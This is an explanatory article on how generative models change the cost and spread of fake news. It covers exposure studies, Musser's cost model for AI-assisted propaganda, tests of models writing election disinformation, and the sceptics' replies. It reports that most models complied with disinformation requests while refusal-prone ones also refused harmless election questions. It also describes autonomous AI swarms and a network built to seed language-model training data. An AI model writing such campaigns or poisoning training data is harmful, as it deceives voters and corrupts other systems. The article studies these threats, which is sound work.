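# AI-generated misinformation and fake news: how generative models change the cost and spread of false content

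## What fake news is, and what generative models add to it

AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading content made wholly or largely by a generative model, an AI system that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. A generative model for text is called a language model, and the chatbot ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on one. Language models make articles cheap to write, translate and vary. This helps both small honest publishers and people who publish falsehoods, and researchers disagree about how much the help to people who publish falsehoods matters.

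Worry about fake news is old. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) mentions a 1925 Harper's Magazine article, "Fake news and the public", whose author complained that new technologies had made it hard to tell rumour from fact. The worry revived with the American election of 2016, and again in 2019, when language models began to produce passable news reports.

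### Terms, and one false article

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not its author means to deceive. Disinformation is such content spread with intent to deceive. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also defines misinformation regardless of intent, but *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review for the UK Government Office for Science, limits the word to falsehoods that people share without meaning harm. The broad definition is more practical because intent is hard to establish and changes as content spreads. People who believe a deliberate fabrication pass it on without meaning to deceive. As *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (Chen and Shu, 2023) points out, a language model can also produce false statements that its user never asked for, so a false article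 may involve no intent to deceive.

Fake news is false content that borrows the authority of journalism by taking the form of a news report. Lazer, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *The science of fake news*, define it by its publisher. A fake news outlet copies the look of journalism but lacks the editorial procedures that make journalism reliable. Most of the measurements below follow them and classify whole sites, so researchers don't have to judge every story. This method counts true reports on fake news sites as fake and misses false reports in good newspapers. A rival definition, which *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* describes as widely cited, covers only articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false", so applying it requires proving intent. The phrase still has a specific meaning, but Baird and colleagues note that many researchers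 and officials now avoid it because politicians use it as a weapon.

Content farms and influence operations come up repeatedly as producers of fake news. A content farm is a site that publishes large amounts of low-cost material, usually for advertising income. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert campaign to shape public opinion.

A case from November 2023 shows how hard these categories can be to apply. Global Village Space, a Pakistani news site, published a story headlined "Israeli Prime Minister's psychiatrist commits suicide". It named a Dr Moshe Yatom and described a suicide note that blamed Benjamin Netanyahu. No evidence supports any of it. Full Fact's *Claim Benjamin Netanyahu's psychiatrist took his own life* traced the story to a satirical blog post from 2010. According to New Straits Times' *Proliferating news sites spew AI-generated fake stories* (2024), the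 ratings company NewsGuard concluded that a substantial part of the site's output, including this story, appeared to come from AI tools reworking other outlets' material. In another of the site's articles, NewsGuard (2023) found a leftover chatbot remark about having tried to make the rewritten text "Google-friendly". The site probably used AI to turn the satire into a news report. The result is misinformation and fake news, but nobody outside the site can tell whether it was also disinformation, because that depends on whether anyone there meant to deceive.

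### From production to action

A false article does harm only at the end of a five-step process. Someone produces it, and someone distributes it by publishing it on a site, posting it, or getting a platform's ranking system to show it. People are then exposed to it, and the number of people or views it gets is its reach. Some of them believe it, and a few of those act on the belief by voting differently, refusing a vaccine, or sending money. Engagement (likes, shares, replies and clicks) is mostly part of distribution, although people often quote it as if it measured belief.

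Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 false articles each reach 200 people, that 5% of readers believe what they read and that 1% of believers act. Then, if no two articles share a reader,

1,000 × 200 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 100 people act.

If production grows tenfold while the time people spend reading stays the same, the 10,000 articles compete for the same readers and reach 20 people each, so the result is still 100. Cheaper production matters only to the extent that its effects carry through to the later steps in the chain. Extra articles might reach people the old ones missed, or better-tailored text might raise the share who believe from 5% to 6%, which would bring the total to 120 without any additional articles.

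Evidence about one link is therefore weak evidence about the next. Lazer and colleagues warn that "exposure does not equal impact", and that share counts can mislead even about exposure, since a story shared by millions of automated accounts may have hardly any human readers. The experts Baird and colleagues consulted saw most of the danger in distribution. In their view, a falsehood does little harm to society unless it is amplified on a large scale.

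The story about the psychiatrist spread beyond the site that published it. Posts with a screenshot of the headline appeared on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. NewsGuard's *AI-Generated Site Sparks Viral Hoax Claiming the Suicide of Netanyahu’s Purported Psychiatrist* documents that a host on Iranian state television cited the article and sent viewers to the site. In March 2024 the article still headed the site's list of popular articles. It is unknown how many people believed it. The language model also contributed less than it first appears, because Iran's Fars News Agency had run the same claim in June 2010 without one. The 2023 version added a new date and an English-language page that looked like news.

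### How much fake news people saw before generative models

The best measurements of exposure from before 2022 are American. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review from 2020, cites a database of 156 fake articles from the 2016 campaign that users shared 38 million times. Of these articles, 115 favoured Donald Trump and 41 favoured Hillary Clinton. The same research estimated that the average American adult read and remembered at least one fake article. The two figures are compatible, since 38 million shares among roughly 250 million adults come to about one share for every six or seven adults.

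Grinberg and colleagues studied how much fake news individual voters could have seen on Twitter. They matched voter registration records to Twitter accounts and studied 16,442 accounts that were active between August and early December 2016. For each voter, they sampled tweets from the accounts the voter followed, kept the political tweets with links, and checked the links against lists of fake news sites. Fake sources made up 5.0% of these potential exposures. But 1% of the voters accounted for 80% of the exposures to fake sources, and 0.1%, about 16 accounts, accounted for 80% of the sharing. After the researchers excluded these extreme accounts, 1.18% of the political links in the average voter's feed came from fake sources. The average voter had about 204 potential exposures to fake sources in the last month of the campaign, and would have seen about ten of them if people see 5% of what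 appears in their feeds.

Exposure also differed by political side. Among voters on the right, 16.3% got at least 5% of their political links from fake sources, compared with 2.5% on the left. Sites that published almost nothing but fabrications accounted for only 0.7 percentage points of the 5.0%. The rest came from outlets with some real content and bad or doubtful editing, so even this small figure depends a good deal on a broad definition of fake sources.

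Twitter users are not typical Americans, and Americans get most of their news from television. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, therefore combined panels from the audience-measurement firms Nielsen and Comscore that covered television, desktop computers and phones from 2016 to 2018. The average adult spent about 460 minutes a day on media of all kinds. News took up at most 14.2% of that time, and people spent more than five minutes on television news for every minute on online news. Fake news sites took up 0.15%, which is about 40 seconds a day and roughly 1% of the time spent on news. The percentages in the two studies differ largely because the first is a share of political links on one platform and the second is a share of everything people watched and read.

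Fake news sharing was still concentrated among a few people at the next election. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered voters in the autumn of 2020 and found that 2,107 of them, 0.3%, shared 80% of the fake news. Of the voters studied, 5.2% followed at least one of these supersharers. The earlier team had suspected that many of the heaviest sharers used software to post, but the larger study found little sign of that. The supersharers were 58 years old on average, and three quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, apparently made by hand.

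This baseline can be read as reassuring, because a small group saw most of the fake news, a smaller group shared it, and neither seems to have lacked material. But it would be hasty to treat 0.15% as a measure of harm, and Allen and colleagues do not.

 

Allen and colleagues acknowledge that fake stories could have an outsized effect per minute, or a large effect on a few groups. Their method also misses false claims in reputable outlets and posts without links. Fake stories may be harder to spot when they are rare. *The news we use*, a review of the stimuli in psychological experiments, cites a study in which people who saw 80% real headlines and 20% fake ones were worse at spotting the fakes than people who saw the reverse. These measurements would also be difficult to repeat today, because lists of known fake sites work when such sites are few and long-lived, but go stale quickly when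 a new site costs almost nothing to fill.

### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

Fear of fake news influenced how language models were released almost from the start. On 14 February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed benefits such as writing assistants and translation, but also possible misuses, the first of which was misleading news articles. The company withheld the full model. GPT-2 was clumsy by later standards. On familiar topics it produced a reasonable sample about half the time, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

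OpenAI then released the model in stages, with a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back the large versions of Grover, a similar model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found people with little apparent technical skill discussing misuse on public forums during those nine months, but no direct misuse there. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and skilled criminals would be harder to observe, and predicted that the threat would grow once somebody offered an easy-to-use public interface.

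GPT-3 followed in May 2020. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reports a test in which people judged whether a machine had written news articles of about 200 words. They were right 86% of the time for a control model and about 52% of the time for the largest GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports much the same result with other evaluators, who were right 57.9% of the time for GPT-2 and 49.9% for GPT-3. In the GPT-3 trials, evaluators answered "human" two thirds of the time, although a machine had written half the texts.

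In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, giving anyone with a browser an easy way to request an article. Baird and colleagues place the turning point at March 2023, when AI-generated content first appears as a separate category in their coding of European fact-checkers' monthly briefs. By mid-2026, Wei and colleagues described models that fabricate news, adapt it to a locality and translate it within seconds. Fluency had largely stopped being an obstacle for short news items by 2020. Although the models of late 2026 are several generations past GPT-3, the bigger changes since 2020 are in who can use the models and how much of the work they do.

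### Three kinds of diversity

The same fall in cost affects how varied published content is. The word "diversity" causes confusion here because it can refer to wording, to topics and viewpoints, or to publishers. Diversity of wording is the easiest to count. One crude measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. Counting site names overstates the diversity of publishers if one owner runs fifty sites.

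Variety of wording, publishers and topics can move in different directions. A content farm that publishes 500 paraphrases of one agency report under 50 names adds some variety of wording and makes the publishers appear much more varied, but it adds no new topic. A village newspaper that uses a language model to cover council meetings for the first time adds a topic and a publisher, though its prose may be much like everyone else's. This tendency for texts written with the same models to become alike is called homogenisation.

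For topics, a standard summary is entropy, a number that is higher when content is spread evenly over many topics and lower when it is concentrated on a few. If topic *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of all articles, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm. Four topics with 25% each give −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 1.39. If one topic takes 85% and the other three 5% each, the first contributes 0.14 and each of the others 0.15, for a total of 0.59. Raising *e* to the power *H* turns the result back into a number of topics: the even mixture is worth 4 equal topics, the lopsided one about 1.8.

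Entropy does not measure whether articles are true. Adding a fifth topic made up entirely of fabricated stories, with all five topics given equal shares, raises *H* from 1.39 to 1.61. A higher value may therefore reflect new reporting or new fabrication, and only someone who reads the articles can tell which.

Generative models make content cheaper to produce, which helps more people publish on more subjects, including people who publish falsehoods. Measures that make publishing harder or filter what is published can limit falsehoods, but they can also shut out honest newcomers. Some researchers conclude that cheap generation changes the problem of misinformation. Others think the fears are overblown because readers' attention and demand limit how far falsehoods spread. A third view is that the wider range of content is itself worth protecting.

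## The case that cheap generation changes the problem

People who think cheap generation changes the problem usually start with labour. DiResta, who studies online propaganda, wrote in The Atlantic in 2020 that "in the past, propaganda needed human hands to write it". Her example was China's "50-cent party", whose members supposedly earned that much for each pro-government comment and were posting an estimated 450 million comments a year by 2016. Few organisations can pay for writing on that scale. VentureBeat's *OpenAI, Georgetown, Stanford study finds LLMs can boost public opinion manipulation* quotes Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who expected language models to "drive down costs of generating content" and reduce the number of people an operation needs. A smaller staff also makes an operation easier to keep secret.

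*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) concedes that fraud, propaganda and defamation are far older than AI, but argues that AI has changed their economics, a change it calls "cost collapse". Work that used to take a skilled designer, voice actor or video editor now takes a request to a model. As a result, more people can do this work, they can act on an intention sooner, and they can keep trying until the result suits the audience.

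All the extra articles compete for readers' limited attention, which is still an obstacle for this argument. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) offer a way past it in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, because they worry about more than volume. They describe swarms of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's responses and run "with minimal human oversight". Varied wording defeats detectors that look for copied text, so the accounts last longer. Adapting lets the swarms favour messages that people respond to. A crowd of apparently independent voices may also persuade people where one article would not, since people take many of their opinions from what their peers seem to think.

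Schroeder and colleagues have a reply to the best-known counterexample, a large Twitter operation run in 2016 by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda company. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign of the "cost, cadence, and iteration limits" of an operation with human staff. They have a point, since the failure of a hand-run campaign is little evidence that an automated one would fail. But it isn't evidence that an automated one would succeed either, and they present the harms as conditional on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

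### What a propaganda post costs

Propagandists pay so little for human labour that it was unclear at first whether models would save them money. Some participants in a 2020 workshop on GPT-3 thought human labour might remain cheaper. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, built a mathematical model to compare the costs. It covers short social media posts, but with different inputs the same equations can apply to articles.

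When people write everything in an operation, each post costs *w*/*L*, where *w* is a writer's hourly wage in dollars and *L* is the number of posts the writer produces an hour. Musser took both figures from Russian job advertisements and press investigations. Wages at the Internet Research Agency and an apparently related outfit, Cyber Front Z, ran from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. The agency expected five or six tweets an hour from its Twitter staff, while Cyber Front Z expected 20 to 25 comments an hour. A post therefore costs between 6 cents and $1.91, and the average over the whole range is 44 cents.

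Now give the writer a language model. The person stops writing and becomes a reviewer, who requests a post, reads it, and either approves it (perhaps after a light edit) or throws it away. Three more numbers come in:

- *α* is how many times faster reviewing is than writing. A reviewer gets through *αL* outputs an hour, so each one costs *w*/(*αL*) in wages.
- *IC* is the computing cost of one output.
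- *p* is the share of outputs that the operation can use.

The operator pays for the rejected outputs too, so a usable post costs

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p*

and the model saves money whenever this is less than *w*/*L*.

Suppose that someone reviews outputs five times as fast as they write posts (*α* = 5), half the outputs are usable (*p* = 0.5), and computing costs $0.01 per output (*IC* = $0.01). Reviewing one output costs $0.44/5 = $0.088 in wages, or $0.098 with computing. Since only half the outputs are usable, each usable post costs $0.098/0.5, or about $0.20, which is 55% less than the $0.44 a human writer costs. If everything else stays the same, the saving disappears when *p* falls to 0.098/0.44, or about 0.22. Because computing is such a small part of the cost, a rough rule that ignores prices is that the model saves money when *α* is greater than 1/*p*. With *α* = 5, a little more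 than one output in five has to be usable.

The least certain of these numbers is *α*. Nobody had timed propagandists, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers who use tools that suggest code. Musser then drew 10,000 random sets of values from the plausible ranges and repeated the calculation for each. On average, the model broke even when 25% of its posts were usable, with 95% of the results between 12% and 51%. A model whose posts were usable 75% of the time cut the cost of content by more than two thirds, saving about $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. In CSET's plain-language summary, *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, Musser calls it "all but certain" that a well-run team of people and models would save money on content.

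Campaigns of 10 million posts exist. Using Twitter's data on accounts it had removed, Musser estimates that accounts linked to Serbia had posted about 17 million times by the end of 2021, as had accounts linked to Saudi Arabia, and that accounts linked to Turkey had posted about 15 million times. But a saving of $3 million on such a campaign is modest for a government. Musser cites a finding that states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations in less than two years. The saving probably matters more to people who could not afford an operation before. In the worked example above, 100,000 posts cost $44,000 by hand and about $20,000 with a model and a reviewer.

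Companies that run the models could cancel the savings by monitoring customers' requests and closing propagandists' accounts. Musser assumes that each closure costs the operator between half an hour and two hours of someone's wages. If human writers are the only alternative, catching 4% of all outputs is enough to cancel the savings from a model that is usable 75% of the time. Monitoring adds less to the operator's costs when there is an open model, which anybody can download and run unobserved. If the open model works 90% as well as the monitored one, the operator switches to it once the chance of detection reaches about 0.2% per output. Monitoring would then add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts.

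By the same logic, almost no one has a financial reason to train a propaganda model in secret. Musser compares a $4.6 million training run with spending $600 to adapt an open model whose posts are usable 85% of the time. Even if every post from the expensive model were usable, it would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts.

### How often the output is usable

Musser leaves *p* open because it depends on the model and the task. The best evidence on it for false news comes from *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 13 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama 3 (April 2024), on 2,200 requests for material that a British election disinformation campaign could use. Half of the requests were for false information about how and when to vote in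 particular towns, and half were for invented claims about 50 members of Parliament. The material covered a whole campaign, with openings of news articles, profiles for fake accounts, posts about the news and replies to those posts. The researchers did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

Most of the models complied with the requests. Only three (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) openly refused more than 10% of the requests in either half. Across all models, the rate of open refusal was 12.4% for the claims about politicians and 6.8% for the voting claims. Some other outputs failed because they were incoherent or toned down the message, but 83.5% of those failures came from the five oldest models. The models that refused often were also likely to refuse harmless questions about the election, and they refused less when asked to write as a left-wing person than as a right-wing one.

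Williams and colleagues then asked 2,340 people in Britain to label the material as human or AI. For each stage of the campaign, a participant saw 15 items by one model and 15 by human writers, in random order. Nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time. Llama 3's items were labelled human 62% of the time and Gemini's 59%, both higher than the rates for the human-written items shown beside them. Participants who mistook more AI items for human also mistook more human items for AI, so convincing machine text may reduce trust in honest writers.

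These results suggest that by 2024 the better models were well above Musser's 25%, at least for short texts in English. But the news articles in the test were only two sentences long, which leaves little room for mistakes. For every model, at least 12% of the items fooled fewer than half the judges. The models did worst on the local voting claims, and local knowledge is what foreign propagandists have tended to lack. Most importantly, readers may be sure that a person wrote an article and still not believe it.

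In the study's cost comparison, a Chinese content firm charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten articles a day would cost $4,500 a month. The same volume from Gemini would cost 30 cents, a saving of 99.99%, compared with 55% in the worked example above. The saving is larger mostly because Williams and colleagues leave out the cost of a reviewer, which Musser includes.

### The sum at the prices of late 2026

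AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and Musser assumed 40 tokens per post. In 2023, a million output tokens from GPT-4 cost $60. In late 2026, OpenAI charges $50 for the same number from its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, $10 from the mid-range GPT-6 Sol and 50 cents from GPT-6 Luna. At Luna's price, the text of a post costs 0.002 cents.

The real cost is higher, because the customer also pays for the instructions and for any reasoning the model writes before it answers. If each post takes 500 tokens of instructions and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, which is a generous estimate, it costs about 0.06 cents with Luna, 1.1 cents with Sol and 5.7 cents with Astra. The best model may well cost more per post than the one cent in the worked example, but that hardly matters for propaganda, since a short post doesn't require the best model.

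With these numbers for Luna, and with *w*/*L* = $0.44 and *α* = 5 as before, the sum comes out like this:

| Method | Cost per post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| Reviewer reads everything, *p* = 0.5, computing at $0.01 | $0.20 | $2.0 million |
| Reviewer reads everything, *p* = 0.5, Luna | $0.18 | $1.8 million |
| Reviewer reads everything, *p* = 0.95, Luna | $0.09 | $0.9 million |
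| Reviewer reads one post in twenty, Luna | $0.005 | $50,000 |
| No reviewer, Luna | $0.0006 | $6,000 |

Cheaper computing alone lowers the cost from 20 cents to 18, and better output halves that to 9. The cost cannot fall further as long as somebody reads every post. Almost all of the remaining saving depends on removing that human review.

With GPT-3, operators had good reason to keep a human reviewer. *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* describes a survey experiment with American respondents in which GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive on their own. They became more persuasive when a person edited the request or picked the best results, and under some conditions they then matched the foreign propaganda on which they were modelled. A reviewer can also catch mistakes that expose a campaign, such as the standard ChatGPT refusal message that gave away a network of Twitter accounts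 in April 2023. Yet even in 2023, Musser thought full automation could work for campaigns meant only to distract people, where the quality of each post doesn't matter.

Models have since improved by several generations, and operators probably have little reason to pay someone to read every short post in a major language. The case for skipping full review is weaker elsewhere. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) suggests that gaps in languages and training data may limit fully autonomous operations in Mali and Ethiopia. One bad post also does more damage to a campaign built on a few carefully kept false identities than to one that floods a hashtag. Operators will probably check samples, which is enough to cut about 99% of the cost of human writing in the table.

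### Why honest articles become relatively dearer

Generative models arguably give publishers of false content an advantage over honest publishers, even though both can use them, because the models cut the cost of writing by more than they cut the cost of finding out what is true.

Suppose an honest article costs $200 to write and $200 to check, while a false one costs $200 to write and isn't checked. (These figures are invented.) The honest article costs twice as much as the false one. If a language model cuts the cost of writing to $10, both publishers save $190, but the honest article now costs $210 and the false one $10, so the honest one costs 21 times as much.

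Although both publishers saved the same amount, the ratio of their costs matters because an article's earnings determine whether it is profitable. Suppose an ordinary article brings in $30 of advertising. That would not have covered either publisher's costs at the old prices. At the new prices, the false article makes a profit of $20, while the honest one still loses $180. Publishers who only need to cover their costs will therefore enter the market for false articles.

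Zhang and Zhang (2025) derive this result formally in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*. They assume that AI can replace human labour in low-quality content but mainly assists it in high-quality content, where human judgement remains necessary. When AI gets cheaper, producers of low-quality content shift more work to it, and their costs fall faster than those of high-quality producers. The paper concludes that cheaper AI raises the supply of low-quality content and leaves society worse off. Most of this follows from the assumption, which is an empirical claim that could turn out false. If models also cut the cost of checking to $20, the honest article in the example would cost $30 against $10, and it would break even.

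Cheap articles are cheap because nobody checks them, and some of them are true. A site that rewrites agency reports without reading them will publish many true stories, at the same cost as a site that makes everything up. The argument from relative cost therefore implies that unchecked content will grow, and how much of that content is misinformation depends on what the sites copy and why.

### A market with truth and lies

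Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model the whole news market, including the relative cost of producing true and untrue information. Producers can publish either kind, and they earn advertising money in proportion to the time people spend on their content. An untrue item costs a fraction *θ* (theta) of what a true one costs. A share *ω* (omega) of readers are informed, which means they recognise every untrue item without effort and ignore it. The other readers cannot tell true items from untrue ones at all.

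A producer who publishes something true can earn from both groups, and a producer who publishes a lie earns only from the uninformed. Lies are cheaper, however, so they can still be the better business. As more producers turn to lies, true items become scarce, and each one gets more of the informed readers' time. At some point a true item earns enough extra to make up for its extra cost, and the market settles there. In the simple version, where both groups value news equally, the share of untrue items in new output is

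*P* = 1 − *B*^(1/(1 − *σ*)), with *B* = [*ω*/(1 − *ω*)] × [*θ*/(1 − *θ*)]

Here *σ* (sigma), a number between 0 and 1, describes how quickly readers tire of additional news. If *B* is above 1, nobody publishes lies. That condition simplifies to *ω* + *θ* being greater than 1.

This formula can be applied to the invented articles above. With *σ* at 0.5, the value that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use for their diagrams, *P* = 1 − *B*². At the old prices *θ* was 200/400 = 0.5, so if half the readers are informed, *B* is exactly 1 and there are no lies. At the new prices, with half still informed, *θ* is 10/210, *B* is 0.05, and lies make up 99.75% of what producers publish. If 90% of readers are informed, the share is still 80%. More than 95% would have to be informed to keep lies out altogether.

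Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet make no forecast, and such percentages shouldn't be read as one. Making up a story was already much cheaper than reporting one in 2016, yet fake news sites took up only about 1% of the time Americans spent on news. Either nearly all readers were informed, which is hard to believe, or the model omits something that limited false news.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model leaves out reputation, so a producer's lies today have no effect on its income tomorrow. They make this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, but acknowledge that dropping it might matter a good deal. They mention a field experiment in which worry about AI-generated misinformation lowered trust in news generally but raised demand for the most trusted outlets. The model also divides readers into those who can tell true from false perfectly and those who can't do it at all, though most people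 are somewhere in between and do better on some subjects than on others. It also omits subscriptions, which reward a publisher for being reliable over years. In the model, uninformed readers divide their time among producers in proportion to how much each one publishes, so a site that doubles its output automatically gets more of their attention.

The direction of the result looks more certain than its size. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are fairly confident that AI lowers *θ*, for the reason the invented articles illustrate, but they are less sure of its effect on *ω*. Producers can use AI to make lies harder to spot, and readers can use it to spot them. The paper calls this contest the "drone war effect". Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet presume that producers are winning, because people rarely use AI to verify what they read and the tools make errors, but they describe the question as open.

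A second danger in the model is that AI summaries reduce the amount of true information, even if the share of lies stays the same. People who get their news from a summary no longer visit the publisher, so the publisher loses advertising income and produces less. In the extreme case, nobody finds it worthwhile to gather news at all.

### The missing cost of distribution

The main weakness of Musser's cost model is that it leaves out the cost of distributing a post. Musser acknowledges this and adds that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content.

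Distribution costs can greatly reduce the saving from AI. Suppose that accounts and everything else needed to get a post seen cost $1 per post, again an invented figure. A post by a human writer then costs $1.44 and a post from the worked example $1.20, so the saving falls from 55% to 17%. Even if the content were free, the operator would save only 31%. Critics who regard distribution as the bottleneck can therefore accept every number in Musser's model and still doubt that cheaper generation matters much. The market model has a similar gap, because it allocates uninformed readers' attention by output, as if publishing an article were enough to get it read.

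Defenders of the view can answer that part of the work of distribution is writing. A fake account needs a profile, a history of posts and replies to other users, and Williams and colleagues found that models would write profiles and replies as well as articles. The swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe would also run the accounts. If they worked as described, the $1 in the example would fall along with the 44 cents. But platforms also remove fake accounts, and Musser lists the difficulty of keeping large networks undetected as one of the limits on how far an operation can grow. Better writing helps accounts avoid detection only to the extent that platforms identify fakes by how they write.

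Volume alone may be enough when the intended audience is the programs that collect text for training language models. Schroeder and colleagues infer that these programs are the main audience of the pro-Russian "Pravda" network, because it duplicates articles across hundreds of web addresses, is awkward to use and has few human visitors. An operator with that aim doesn't need followers or anyone who believes the articles, as long as the text ends up in the training data.

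## The case that the fears are overblown

Cheaper writing matters little if the cost of writing never limited misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made this case in *Misinformation reloaded?*, within a year of ChatGPT's release. They called three common worries overblown: that generative models would increase the quantity, the quality and the personalisation of misinformation. They set aside a fourth, about falsehoods that models produce by mistake, because they saw no clear way for well-meaning users to spread such errors widely. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the argument in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, keeping the conclusion but making several concessions.

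### Quantity

A larger supply of misinformation finds more readers only if people want more of it than they can already get, and Simon and colleagues see no sign that they do. False stories are rarely behind a paywall, as good journalism often is, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. The people who read many have the same access as everyone else, but they trust institutions less or are stronger partisans, and they seek these stories out. Similarly, conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular where there is more corruption.

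Attention is also finite, so new falsehoods mostly compete with old ones. This argument depends on the premise that the share of attention going to false content is set by what readers want rather than by how much publishers produce. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's market model assumes the opposite for uninformed readers, which is largely why it can produce such alarming percentages.

The premise would fail if people who never sought out false news began to see much more of it as output grew, or if people read falsehoods that nobody had bothered to make before. The second seems more likely. In 2016, American partisans had all the false stories about national politics they could want, but hardly anyone was inventing news in small languages about council by-elections. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect in "data voids", subjects with little other content, but they see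 no reason why it should do better than authentic content even there.

### Quality

False stories have seldom needed to look realistic. Photoshop has let people fake convincing images for decades, but many producers of misinformation still prefer a real photograph with a false caption. Simon and Altay think such crude material survives because it is good enough for people who already like the story it supports. Higher quality can even make misinformation less effective, since a very clean video may look staged and a more plausible story is often duller. The source matters more than the quality. A shaky phone video from the BBC convinces more people than a flawless one from a stranger, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it.

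Simon and colleagues point out that models can improve reliable news too, and that people read far more of it than misinformation. They estimate that to tip the balance towards misinformation, AI would have to raise its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. Simple arithmetic gives about that range. If 1 in 100 articles that people read is false, a 1% gain in the appeal of the other 99 adds 0.99 of an article, and the false one would have to become 99% more appealing to add as much. If 5 in 100 are false, the ratio is 95 to 5, or 19 to 1.

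This calculation is less reassuring than it looks because it offsets harms with benefits. If readership of false articles doubled from 1% to 2%, twice as many people might act on a false cure, and better journalism for everyone else would not help them.

The argument about quality depends on the claim that a falsehood's source and its fit with people's beliefs determine whether it succeeds. An experiment could refute this by showing people crude and well-made versions of the same false claim from the same source, and finding that the better version convinced far more people or spread much further. Even if the claim holds, forgers can imitate a trusted source. Simon and Altay write that AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy, but it can help with such imitation. Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026) describes two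 fake local television reports that circulated before the midterms, one of them accusing the politician Sherrod Brown of sexual assault. Both had AI-generated voices, and NewsGuard linked the Brown clip to a Russian influence operation. Forgers copied station logos long before AI, but AI has made a convincing newsreader easier to fake.

The two camps have moved closer on one point. Simon and Altay now assume that cheaper high-quality content helps producers of misinformation proportionally more than it helps reliable publishers, since newsrooms have reputations to lose and use AI cautiously. That is close to the argument from relative cost, but they still deny that this advantage makes much difference to what voters believe.

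### Personalisation

A model can write a different message for every voter, which would cost too much with human writers. To use those messages, a campaign must also know something about each voter and deliver the message to them. Simon and colleagues argue that generative models help with neither, so the cost of reaching people is still the main limit.

Simon and Altay also doubt that tailoring messages achieves much. They cite work by Hackenburg and Margetts, who found that GPT-4's political messages were persuasive but that tailored ones were not statistically significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. American experiments suggest that tailoring a message to more than a few attributes brings diminishing returns. Political persuasion of any kind is hard. In one field trial, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight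 months, and the effect on turnout was very small.

Part of this argument, that language models hold no direct information about their users, was defensible in 2023 but is now out of date. By 2025 ChatGPT and Gemini stored users' preferences, and researchers had shown that GPT-4 could guess where people lived and what they did for work from their Reddit posts. Simon and Altay reply that AI companies are unlikely to give campaigns access to such data, and that a tailored message still has to compete for attention.

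If that data did become available, the argument would depend on the finding that a tailored message adds little to the best general one. A campaign could test this by spending the same amount to reach two random groups, sending one group the best single message and the other individual messages written by a current model. A clear gap in votes between the groups would refute the argument. Conversations with chatbots are harder for sceptics to dismiss, because a chatbot can answer a person's objections, and such exchanges have changed minds in experiments. But the participants were paid to take part, and few voters are likely to start a debate with a propagandist's chatbot.

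### Replies to the argument

Averages can hide the small groups that matter most. In the 2016 Twitter data, 1% of voters accounted for 80% of exposures to fake sources, so a voter in that group had roughly 400 times as many exposures as one outside it. Simon and colleagues cite this concentration to support their case, since these readers already have more false news than they can get through. That is a fair point about how much they read, but it doesn't address what they do afterwards. A few hundred people who harass election officials can do serious harm without changing any average. The averages also come mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and Simon and colleagues accept that AI might do more damage elsewhere.

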